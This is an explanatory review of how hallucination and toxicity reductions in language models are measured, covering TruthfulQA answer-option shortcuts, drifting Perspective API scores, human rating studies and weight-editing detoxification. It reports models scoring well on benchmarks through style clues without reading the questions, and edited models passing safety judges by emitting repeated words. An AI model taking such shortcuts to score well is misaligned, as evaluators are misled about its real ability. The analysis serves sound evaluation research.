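TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version has a different weakness, because the options can give away the answer. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and the options include smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing and only one option can be right, so both must be wrong. On other questions, most of the false options resemble each other and the true one stands out.

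Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree using these two tricks could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. In a working version, a language model applied the tricks and got about two-thirds right, compared with 22% for guessing.

*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, from the team that created the benchmark, responds with a version that has only one true and one false option per question. It argues that past results are probably still valid, because nearly all the models tested did better with two options than with the original longer list. If the extra options had helped, the models should have done better with the list. That argument is weak, because guessing alone scores 50% with two options and much less with five or six.

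A better reason to keep the old results is that the original scoring method never showed the model the options together, so it could not look for the odd one out. The tricks are mainly a problem for later studies that put the whole list of options in the prompt.

The answer options in the new version also contain clues to which one is true. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model on the options from half of the questions. The model then picked the true option 83% of the time on the other half, without seeing the questions.

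*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) looked for clues that a person could understand, using six features of an answer's style, including its length, amount of hedging and number of negations. A basic classifier with only these features told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, or 62.5% without the negation count. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is expected in a test of misconceptions, where the true answer is often "No, that's a myth". But ITI learns its steering directions from TruthfulQA's own answers, so it may partly learn to deny things.

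Models don't necessarily use these clues. Namjoo and colleagues removed the most revealing pairs, leaving 476 of 790, and the classifier then performed close to chance. The ranking of 14 models stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.915. If the models had relied heavily on style, the ranking would probably have changed more.

HaluEval, a benchmark used mostly for testing detectors, has a worse problem. In its question-answering part, hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3, so a detector can do very well by counting words. HaluBench, a later benchmark, has the same problem because it takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from that part.

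### How reliable are LLM judges?

Free-form answers avoid the problems of multiple choice, but a person or a model has to mark them. LLM judges do this much better when they have a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues compared several scorers on maths problems, where a program can check the answers exactly, and measured each scorer's agreement with that check on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with a reference. Agreement may be lower for factual answers, which are harder to compare than mathematical ones.

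On TruthfulQA, two judges can disagree about whether a method works at all. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested TRACE-LD, a small trained add-on that adjusts a model's token scores. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 100 TruthfulQA questions with and without it:

| Judge | Greedy decoding | TRACE-LD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, default instructions | 59% | 60% | +1 |
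| Llama 3.3 70B, detailed marking instructions | 83% | 80% | −3 |
| Qwen 235B | 70% | 49% | −21 |

The first two changes are only one and three answers, so they could be chance. The 21-point drop is too large to dismiss as chance, but without human ratings it's hard to say which judge is right. Giving the same judge new instructions also raised the greedy baseline's score by 24 points, more than the gain reported for almost any mitigation method. Across all 817 questions, TRACE-LD scored 2.0 points below greedy decoding, which could also be chance.

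### TruthfulQA's retired judges

For years, most researchers scored TruthfulQA's free-form answers with GPT-judge, which was built on GPT-3. Its accuracy was 90–96%, which means about 33 to 82 answers misjudged on 817 questions. Lin and colleagues found that it was right 89.5% of the time on answers written by a person, and that a companion model for rating informativeness was right 86.3% of the time on answers from a model it had not been trained on. Li and colleagues, who introduced ITI, rated answers themselves and found that GPT-judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness. They saw no sign that it was biased towards ITI over the untreated model, so the comparison within their paper is probably fair.

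OpenAI then shut down the GPT-3 models that the judges ran on. Researchers at AllenAI, a nonprofit institute, reported in February 2024 that they could no longer use them, and trained two replacements from Llama 2 7B. They warn that the replacements may not work on new prompts. *TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead used GPT-4 to score its steering method.

Nobody can now rerun the original scoring on new answers. If one paper reports 54% with GPT-judge and a later one reports 60% with GPT-4, the six-point difference could come from the method, the judge or both. The comparison is much more reliable when a paper scores both the old and new methods with the same judge. If the original answers were published, as Li and colleagues' were, anyone can also rescore them with a current judge.

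### Changes in the prompt

An average score can stay the same while many of the individual answers change. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this prompt multiplicity. They tested 16 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or of the examples in the prompt. They then calculated:

ambiguity = questions whose answer changed at least once ÷ all questions

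The table gives results for TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. The ± figures are standard deviations across prompts:

| | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: ambiguity | Med-HALT: accuracy | Med-HALT: ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33.0% ± 1.0 | 21.8% | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 17.1% | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31.0% |
| Bloom 7.1B | 23.2% ± 1.3 | 18.4% | 28.5% ± 0.6 | 56.4% |
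| OPT 30B | 22.6% ± 0.9 | 23.4% | 28.3% ± 0.4 | 50.0% |

Llama 2 changed its answer at least once across prompts on about 60% of the medical questions, although its accuracy hardly moved. This measure is strict, since adding prompts can only raise the percentage. The models tested are also old and scored low on Med-HALT, and a model that guesses will change its answers.

Because the averages are steady, a ten-point gain from a mitigation method on one of these benchmarks is unlikely to come from the order of the options. Claims about individual questions are less secure. If a paper reports that a method corrected 200 wrong answers, some of those answers might have changed with any new prompt. A fair control would be to shuffle the prompt without applying the method and count how many answers change.

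Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, while many on Med-HALT appeared or disappeared depending on the prompt. Comparing several answers from the same model can reveal an inconsistent error, but a consistent one will recur in each answer, so correcting it usually takes outside information or further training.

Ganesh and colleagues tested four detectors on three of the benchmarks. The detectors' scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 tests, and between right and wrong answers in six. None of those six was on TruthfulQA, where the models repeat the same misconceptions whatever the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues' conclusion that the detectors measure consistency, not correctness, is therefore a little too strong.

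They tested retrieval as a mitigation on two benchmarks built from Wikipedia. It made more answers consistently right, but some errors that had been consistent now varied with the prompt, probably because rewording a question often brought up a different document. Their search system matched exact words, so one that matches meaning might be less sensitive to rewording. They reworded the questions automatically without checking that the meaning stayed the same, which may have exaggerated the effect.

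### Why benchmarks rank models differently

Even with a perfect scorer and answer key, two hallucination benchmarks can put the same models in opposite orders. Sun's results include an example:

| | TruthfulQA | HaluEval QA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, greedy decoding | 61.1% | 36.6% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, greedy decoding | 76.1% | 39.0% | 62.8% |
| Change when Qwen criticises and revises its answer | +5.9 | +30.5 | +0.9 |
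| Change when Qwen reasons step by step | −0.6 | +29.5 | +16.0 |

Qwen leads by 15 points on TruthfulQA but trails by about 13 on TriviaQA. A model can do well on TruthfulQA by rejecting popular myths, while TriviaQA requires it to remember names and dates. Self-criticism helps Qwen most on TruthfulQA, and step-by-step reasoning helps it most on TriviaQA.

The difference is even greater between a closed-book test, in which the model answers from memory, and a summarisation test, in which the facts are in a supplied article. A true statement that the article doesn't support counts as a hallucination in a summary but earns credit in a closed-book test. A small model that mostly copies sentences from the article could therefore score very well on summarisation and badly on a closed-book test. How readily a model declines to answer also matters much more in a closed-book test, since a model given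 the article rarely needs to decline.

Results can differ even among tests that give the model the facts. For *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) generated documents from a database of invented facts, so the models could not rely on memory and a program could mark the answers without a judge. Some questions asked about people or details that the documents never mentioned. Two large Qwen3 models had nearly the same overall accuracy, 89.8% and 89.3%, but one made up an answer to 14.9% of those questions and the other to 22.8%.

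Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, concludes that finding facts and not inventing them are distinct abilities. However, in one comparison, seven models ranked in almost the same order by overall accuracy as by how rarely they made things up. Overall accuracy presumably includes the trick questions.

The length of the documents mattered too. With about 32,000 tokens of text, the best model invented answers to 1.2% of the questions about missing information. With 200,000 tokens, every model tested did so more than 10% of the time.

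A gain on TruthfulQA, such as DoLa's, is therefore weak evidence that a method will make summaries or document searches more reliable.

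## Do toxicity reductions hold when the scorer changes or people do the rating?

Toxicity reductions usually hold up when people do the rating, and the main methods mostly rank in the same order when the classifier changes. The published numbers are less reliable, because a newer version of the Perspective API can score the same text about ten percentage points lower. After strong detoxification, most of the text that Perspective still rates as highly toxic seems harmless to human raters.

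### How Perspective produces a score

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help moderators find abusive comments. People labelled comments as toxic or not, and Jigsaw trained a classifier to predict their labels. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew (2023) that the team had conversations between people in mind, and that researchers later began using Perspective on generative models. The developers' site, Conversation AI, advises against using Perspective for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors".

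According to documentation quoted on GitHub, a Perspective score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic, so a higher score means that more people would object, not that the text is worse. For this reason, *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration, used language models to rate severity instead. The "8 out of 10" reading also needs qualifying because, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a much higher share than in most real text.

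In tests such as RealToxicityPrompts, researchers use Perspective twice, first to sort the prompts into toxic and non-toxic ones and then to score each continuation without its prompt. Small choices affect the result. Some researchers use a cut-off of 0.7 instead of 0.5. Stopping after 20 tokens can cut a word down to "ass", which the classifier may react to. HELM uses the score of the first passage Perspective picks out, while the original benchmark uses the score of the whole text.

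Researchers can't choose which version of the classifier to use, because Jigsaw offers only the current one. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes one major change, a new model that works directly on characters and handles many languages. Jigsaw has told users that it can't announce every update.

### The same text with new scores

In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020:

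| | Published | Rescored |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46%. (The paper gives 49%, which doesn't match its table, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat the error.) Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic, so roughly 10,300 must have changed the other way.

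The new scores look more accurate, at least for the prompts whose scores changed most. The score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Most of the largest increases were for prompts with unusual compound swear words, which the older version of the scorer had missed. Better scores help moderators but make it harder to compare results from different years.

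HELM had the same problem, because it kept each model's original scores as it added new models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text from all 37 models in April 2023, the toxic fraction changed for 13 of them and 24 models changed rank, though the least toxic models hardly moved. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th to 23rd least toxic as its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because others overtook it. The changes in rank exaggerate the changes in toxicity, since a difference of 1.7 percentage points was enough to move a model 12 places.

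Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored text from GPT-2 Large and from five detoxification methods. The methods were DExperts, PPLM, DAPT (further training on non-toxic text), GeDi (which uses a smaller model to guide each token choice) and UDDIA (which makes the model's word choices depend less on attributes such as race, gender and toxicity). UDDIA's paper was only a few months old, but rescoring the same text lowered its expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained the drop.

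Changing the scorer's version affected the order of the methods less than their scores. In Pozzobon and colleagues' normalised results, where the least toxic system scores 0 and the most toxic scores 1, DExperts stayed at 0 and untreated GPT-2 at 1 on all three toxicity measures. On expected maximum toxicity, GeDi and PPLM moved by no more than 0.01, while DAPT fell by 0.15 and UDDIA rose by 0.11. The finding that DExperts lowers GPT-2's toxicity therefore holds under both versions.

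### How an old baseline creates a false gain

Copying a baseline score from an older paper saves the work of running the older method, but it mixes two versions of the scorer. The apparent gain then has two parts:

apparent gain = (baseline's new score − method's new score) + (baseline's old score − baseline's new score)

The first part is the real gain. The second is the change in the scorer, which has nothing to do with the method. Suppose three invented methods compete with UDDIA in 2023, and their developers compare them with its published score of 33.2% instead of the current 23.6%:

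| Invented method | Its score in 2023 | Apparent gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces exactly the same text as UDDIA | 23.6% | 9.6 points | 0 |
| Produces more toxic text | 28.0% | 5.2 points | −4.4 points |
| Produces less toxic text | 20.0% | 13.2 points | 3.6 points |

UDDIA may have benefited from this, since its paper took the baseline scores from the DExperts paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored everything with the same version, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods. This doesn't prove that UDDIA benefited, because DAPT's relative position also changed, even though its original scores came from the same paper as the other baselines. DAPT's shift shows that an update can affect some methods more than others, so no single conversion factor can correct old scores.

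Old prompt labels cause a similar problem. Researchers often score new continuations but keep the 2020 labels that divide prompts into toxic and non-toxic. The "toxic" group then includes thousands of prompts that the newer version of the scorer rates as non-toxic, which makes models look safer. When Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the prompts, measured toxicity rose, especially for toxic prompts.

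Researchers can fix this by scoring the old and new text on the same day, but only if the earlier researchers published their text. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing it with the date of scoring. They also suggest that maintainers of benchmarks such as HELM keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores have changed, the older models need rescoring too.

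### What human raters found

The most useful human test comes from Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. The team, at DeepMind, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text and tried three methods. One removed training documents with a Perspective score above a threshold, and the strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. Another was an output filter, which wrote up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. If none passed, it kept the one with the lowest score. The third was PPLM. Perspective gave these results:

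| | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The simple output filter did much better than PPLM, the strongest decoding method in Gehman and colleagues' tests.

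Welbl and colleagues had people rate 300 continuations from each version of the model. At least three of the 49 raters judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. The researchers oversampled continuations with high Perspective scores and weighted the ratings to correct for this. The human ratings also showed that the methods reduced toxicity, and the average ratings mostly ranked the versions in the same order as Perspective did.

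Human and automatic scores differed much more for individual texts that Perspective scored highly. As the treatment became stronger, people found fewer toxic texts among the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75. After the strongest treatments, most of these continuations were false alarms.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If a score s is accurate for a collection that is half toxic, the odds that a text with that score is toxic in another collection are:

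odds = s ÷ (1 − s) × r ÷ (1 − r)

Here r is the share of toxic text in the other collection. For a score of 0.8, the first part is 4. If 10% of a model's text is toxic, the odds that a text scoring 0.8 is toxic are 4 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44, which is a probability of 31%. If treatment cuts the toxic share to 2%, the probability falls to about 8%. A text scoring 0.8 is therefore much less likely to be toxic after treatment, even if the classifier recognises toxic text as well as before.

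The word "gay" was common among the false alarms. With the strictest data filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5. A new method could lower the remaining scores just by avoiding that word. Welbl and colleagues therefore doubt that lowering already low scores further would make people find the text any less toxic.

Agreement between the human raters was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because people differ on whether sarcasm or angry political comments are toxic. Ratings from a few people can confirm a large reduction, but not a difference of one or two points.

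A newer classifier and human raters agreed more closely in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026). The researchers edited the weights of Qwen2-7B to make it refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. The classifier labeled 84 English responses unsafe before the edit and 7 after it. Two people, who settled disagreements by discussion, labeled 88 unsafe before and 3 after. Both results support a large reduction, but the researchers chose the model whose writing the editing had damaged least, which probably made its responses easier to judge.

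### Text by and about minority groups

Detoxification can make a model worse at predicting harmless text, which toxicity scores don't measure. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter on GPT-2 Medium. They measured the treated models' perplexity on harmless tweets. Higher perplexity means a model predicts the text less well. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English, a dialect associated with white Americans, and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

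Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between dialects. Untreated GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. With GeDi at the strongest setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high. That figure probably exaggerates the effect on the text GeDi generates, because perplexity is nearly infinite at the method's default setting.

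Xu and colleagues also showed people pairs of continuations, one from GPT-2 and one from a treated model, for 50 prompts in each dialect. People found the text from all four methods less toxic than GPT-2's. But more than 80% found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt, and all four methods produced lower-quality text on African-American English. Welbl and colleagues found almost no loss of quality, with differences of at most 4% in how grammatical, comprehensible and consistent the text was. The studies used different methods, and people choosing between two texts can notice small differences that they miss when rating each text separately.

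Both teams trace the problem to the classifiers and their training data. Raters who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also mention minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues report that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. A method based on such a classifier will also steer the model away from harmless text.

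Welbl and colleagues' data filter harmed predictions of text about some groups more than others. The untreated model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on the text about women. Text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest for the untreated model to predict, yet filtering harmed predictions of that text most. The strictest filter also lowered general ability. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

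Perspective can also suggest a difference between dialects that people don't see. Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts and compared the untreated model with the strictest data filter:

| Dialect of the prompt | Toxicity probability (Perspective) | Average human toxicity rating |
|---|---|---|
| African-American English | 0.72 → 0.22 | 0.11 → 0.02 |
| White-aligned English | 0.59 → 0.14 | 0.10 → 0.04 |

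The two columns use different measures, so only the differences between dialects are comparable. Perspective still scored the filtered model's output as more toxic after prompts in African-American English, but human raters found no such difference. With only 100 samples per cell and standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, though, the human ratings may be too imprecise to show a small difference.

### Choosing between two rewrites

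A classifier can detect a large reduction in toxicity and still predict poorly which of two methods people prefer. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, had Qwen2.5-7B rewrite each of 60 offensive sentences twice, once with a prompt that let it rewrite the whole sentence and once with a prompt that told it to change only the words marked as harmful. All 31 raters compared every pair without knowing which prompt had produced which rewrite, giving 1,860 judgments.

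People preferred the full rewrite for 39 sentences and the limited edit for 15, with no clear winner for six. The full rewrite's lead came from the 30 milder sentences, where it won 26 to 1. On the 30 that Park classed as strongly offensive, the limited edit won 14 to 13. In one example, the limited edit removed a swear word but still called someone "a waste of space", and 25 raters preferred the full rewrite. In another, the limited edit changed "a dumb comment" to "a thoughtful comment", which turned criticism into praise.

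For an automatic comparison, Park combined the fall in Perspective score with BERTScore, a measure of how closely the new sentence resembles the old one:

score = λ × toxicity reduction + (1 − λ) × similarity

On the 30 sentences scored this way, full rewrites reduced toxicity more than limited edits did (0.527 compared with 0.424), but limited edits stayed closer to the original (a similarity of 0.911 compared with 0.862). The limited edit won 87% of the comparisons when only similarity counted, 43% with the weight λ at 0.4, and 23% when only toxicity counted, so a researcher could make either method look better by the choice of λ.

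LLM judges compared all 60 pairs and also preferred full rewrites overall, but they missed the difference between strong and mild sentences. When both the judge and the human majority gave a clear verdict, GPT-4o agreed with people on 67% of sentences and GPT-4o-mini on 69%. For comparison, always choosing the full rewrite would have matched people on 72% of the sentences with a clear human preference (39 of 54). The study covers few sentences and only one rewriting model, and Park alone decided which of the sentences written for the test were mild.

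### One classifier in several roles

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective:

| Role of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A baseline for comparison with other toxicity detectors | 83 |
| Scoring language models, for example in benchmarks and audits | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| The subject of criticism | 18 |

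The categories are approximate. One author assigned them, and a language model's labels, used as a check, matched the author's on the type of use only 80% of the time.

The evaluation is circular if the same classifier filters the training data, guides the model's word choices and then scores the result. Suppose Perspective flags 100 of a model's texts, of which 60 are abusive and 40 are harmless mentions of gay people. A method guided by Perspective could eliminate all 100 and score a 100% reduction. A method guided by careful human labels would eliminate only the 60 abusive texts and score 60%. The first method scores higher only because it also suppresses harmless text. Neither score would count any abuse that Perspective misses.

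Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate how much this has inflated published gains, but Welbl and colleagues' results suggest that circularity can't explain all of them. Their output filter used a different classifier, yet it lowered Perspective scores more than their strictest data filter, which used Perspective. Human raters also confirmed that toxicity had fallen. The check isn't fully independent, because the other classifier was trained on Civil Comments, a dataset released by Perspective's developer, Jigsaw.

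### What happens when Perspective closes

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no help moving to another.

After that, nobody will be able to check a published Perspective score by sending the text back to the service. The affected scores include recent toxicity results from *SGM* (2025), a method for models that process images, and *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), which has a model detect and revise its own toxic text. As with TruthfulQA's retired judges, others can still use another scorer if researchers have published their models' text. If they haven't, someone would have to run the method again and could not compare the result with the original number. Scores from older versions of Perspective were already impossible to reproduce, because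 Jigsaw had replaced the classifier that produced them.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. To protect privacy and respect licences, they released only the scores and record numbers, so users have to get the texts from the original sources. Researchers can use the archive to measure how closely a new scorer matches Perspective on those texts, but not to get Perspective scores for text generated with a new method. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the classifier, which would let researchers score new text.

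The proposed replacements have different weaknesses:

| Scorer | Can researchers keep using one version? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Yes | It learned from Jigsaw's data, treats swearing as toxic whatever the intent, and covers seven languages instead of 18 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | No | OpenAI can change the model behind the name "latest" |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Yes | Results depend on a written definition of harm, which researchers also need to publish |
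| General language models used as judges | Only if the weights are public, or the provider keeps the version available | Results depend on the prompt |

General language models did best in two recent comparisons with human labels. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) tested scorers on posts about otome games, romance games aimed mainly at women. A detector based on DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 of 0.82 on the Chinese site Weibo and 0.64 on Reddit, compared with 0.45 and 0.30 for Perspective and 0.18 and 0.09 for OpenAI's moderation service. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed best with human labels on 766 posts, with a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

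The ranking of the scorers can change with the data. *Optimus* (2025) found that an earlier OpenAI moderation model did slightly better than Perspective, with an average F1 of 74.5% against 70%. The two 2026 studies also used posts written by people, so they don't show how well the scorers would work on text from a detoxified model.

None of the replacements has solved the problem of misjudging harmless text about minorities. Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general models in *Policy Over Purpose*, using 300 posts containing slurs. Some of the slurs were reclaimed, meaning that members of the targeted group use the word with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post. None of the eight systems agreed reliably with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed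 and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

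## Do toxicity reductions carry over to other models, prompts and languages?

Toxicity reductions often carry over when they come from further training on many texts. Training on English examples made models less toxic in 17 languages, and training on text generated with GPT-2 made three newer models less toxic. Reductions from editing a model's weights carry over poorly. On most models, a strong edit removed unsafe answers largely by making the model repeat the same words.

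The early evidence was narrow because researchers developed PPLM, GeDi and DExperts mainly on GPT-2, a 2019 model that continues web text. GPT-2 succeeds if it politely finishes a half-written angry comment, but a chat model asked for a plan to hack a cash machine succeeds only if it refuses. A toxicity classifier such as Perspective might give a hacking plan a low score, because the plan can be polite. Papers on weight editing also call such answers toxic, but this section calls them "unsafe" to distinguish the two problems.

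### Two chat models in 2023

Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023), in *Let the Models Respond*, gave the same training to two early chat models, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B. One version of each model learned from counter-narratives, which answer hateful remarks with reasoned objections. Another learned by reinforcement learning, in which a hate-speech classifier rewarded harmless replies. The models then responded to 5,549 of the most difficult prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, all with a Perspective score of at least 0.5. The table gives the share of toxic responses:

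| | Untreated | Counter-narratives | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 3B | 13% | 9% | 10% |
| Falcon 7B | 10% | 8% | 8% |

Both kinds of training modestly reduced toxicity in both models, by roughly a fifth to a third. Perspective may also have scored the counter-narratives as more toxic than they were. In one example, the trained RedPajama quoted an insult from the prompt to object to it, and the response still scored 0.38.

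### How DINM edits a model

DINM, short for Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring, is a 2024 method of weight editing, which its field calls knowledge editing. Its developers reported that it could make a model safer in a few training steps from a single example. The example consists of an attack (a harmful question inside a prompt designed to get an answer), an unsafe answer and a safe one. The edit then takes four steps:

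1. Run the model on the attack with the safe answer, then on the attack with the unsafe answer, and record the activations at every layer.
2. Calculate how far apart the two sets of activations are at each layer, and call the layer with the largest distance the "toxic" layer.
3. Train part of that layer's weights to make the safe answer more probable after the attack.
4. During this training, penalise any change in how the model answers an ordinary question.

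This example uses two activations per layer, though real layers have thousands. If layer 10 gives (1, 2) for the safe answer and (2, 2) for the unsafe one, the distance between them is 1. If layer 20 gives (1, 2) and (4, 6), the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. DINM therefore edits layer 20, where the distance is larger.

Calling this a "toxic layer" overstates what the calculation shows. A large distance means that the layer represents the two answers differently, which doesn't prove that it causes the unsafe one. Activations also tend to grow in later layers, which alone can increase the distance.

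### Repeated words that pass as safe

*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* independently tests DINM on six models, two each from Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba. It also tests FT-M, which trains a model on the safe answer without first looking for a toxic layer. In the first experiment, the researchers edited a model against one of 50 attacks, tested it, and restored the original weights before editing against the next. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, judged whether each answer was safe.

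Strong DINM edits nearly eliminated unsafe answers, but three of the models then produced almost nothing except repeated words, such as "Car. Car. Car. Car." The judge rated these outputs safe because they contained nothing harmful. The team calls this pseudo-detoxification.

They therefore wrote a program to detect repetition and began counting failures:

failures = unsafe answers + repetitive answers

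Suppose an edited model receives 100 attacks and gives 5 unsafe answers, 60 strings of repeated words and 35 proper refusals. A safety classifier would label 95% of the answers safe, although the model failed 65 times. Even that failure count may be too low, because the program that detects repetition catches only extreme cases and would miss fluent nonsense.

The results for DINM differed greatly between models. The last column gives the settings that later produced the fewest failures on each model. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights:

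| | One strong edit (learning rate 0.0005, 10 steps) | Ten edits in a row | Best learning rate and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Noticeable repetition | Failures fell steadily | 0.0001, 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | Almost all repetition | Repetition rose sharply | 0.00005, 6 |
| Mistral 7B | Almost all repetition | Repetition rose sharply | 0.00005, 2 |
| Ministral 8B | Almost all repetition | Unsafe answers rose | 0.00005, 12 |
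| Qwen2 7B | No noticeable repetition | Worsened after eight edits | 0.0005, 13 |
| Qwen3 8B | Noticeable repetition | Repetition rose sharply | 0.0005, 13 |

The three models that collapsed into repetition in the first test worked best with a learning rate a tenth as high, while Qwen2 happened to receive close to its best settings. The test therefore shows that DINM fails badly when someone copies settings from one model to another, but it overstates how badly a well-tuned edit would do.

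Tuning did not remove the problem, though. The team tried five learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.001, and between 1 and 15 steps. On Mistral 7B, high learning rates eliminated nearly all the unsafe answers but made the text highly repetitive. At low rates, more steps gradually reduced unsafe answers but increased repetition, and the improvement levelled off well before the model was safe. The other models behaved similarly with both methods, except that Qwen2 became noticeably repetitive only with FT-M, not with DINM.

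### Several edits and new prompts

To test whether the method could block more than one attack, the team edited each model against ten attacks in turn, without restoring the weights in between, and retested it on all ten after every edit. Only Llama 2 improved steadily. On Ministral, which didn't become repetitive in this test, edits against one attack seemed to undo the effect of edits against others.

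With only ten attacks, one changed answer moves the failure rate by ten percentage points, and the team tried only one random order of the edits. Small changes in the rate could therefore be chance. The team reasonably argues that a robust method shouldn't depend on the order, but another order might have suited a different model.

Good settings also failed to carry over reliably to new test data. The team chose the best settings using attacks from SafeEdit, the dataset released with DINM, then built a second test from 60 SafeEdit attacks and 40 from another dataset, LinguaSafe. English results on the second test differed from those during tuning and were sometimes much worse.

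The second test also included prompts that the edit hadn't covered, such as the same question without the attack wording or a different question inside the same attack. Only Qwen2 edited with DINM did well on these prompts in all nine languages tested.

### Edits in other languages

The nine languages were English, Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. Gemini translated the 100 attacks, and the team checked the translations by having GPT-4o translate them back into English and look for grammatical errors.

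When the edit and the attacks were in the same language, DINM worked much less well on other models than on Qwen2, especially in Bengali and Hindi. Editing made Ministral less safe in some languages. FT-M was generally weaker than DINM. Edits made in English mostly failed to protect models from attacks in other languages, except for DINM on Qwen2.

For Qwen2, the appendix gives exact counts in Chinese. Before editing, the classifier found 86 unsafe answers to the 100 Chinese attacks, and two human raters found 90. After editing, the counts were:

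| Method | Language of the edit | Unsafe answers, classifier | Unsafe answers, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | Chinese | 5 | 3 |
| DINM | English | 3 | 2 |
| FT-M | Chinese | 82 | 82 |
| FT-M | English | 41 | 41 |

A DINM edit made in English worked as well in Chinese as one made in Chinese. More surprisingly, an FT-M edit made in English cut the number of unsafe Chinese answers from 86 to 41, while one made in Chinese barely changed it. The paper concludes that FT-M's effects hardly carry over between languages, which seems to conflict with this result. Repetition, which these counts leave out, might explain the drop. FT-M had made Qwen2 repeat itself in the earlier experiment, so some of the 59 answers not counted as unsafe may have been repeated words rather than refusals.

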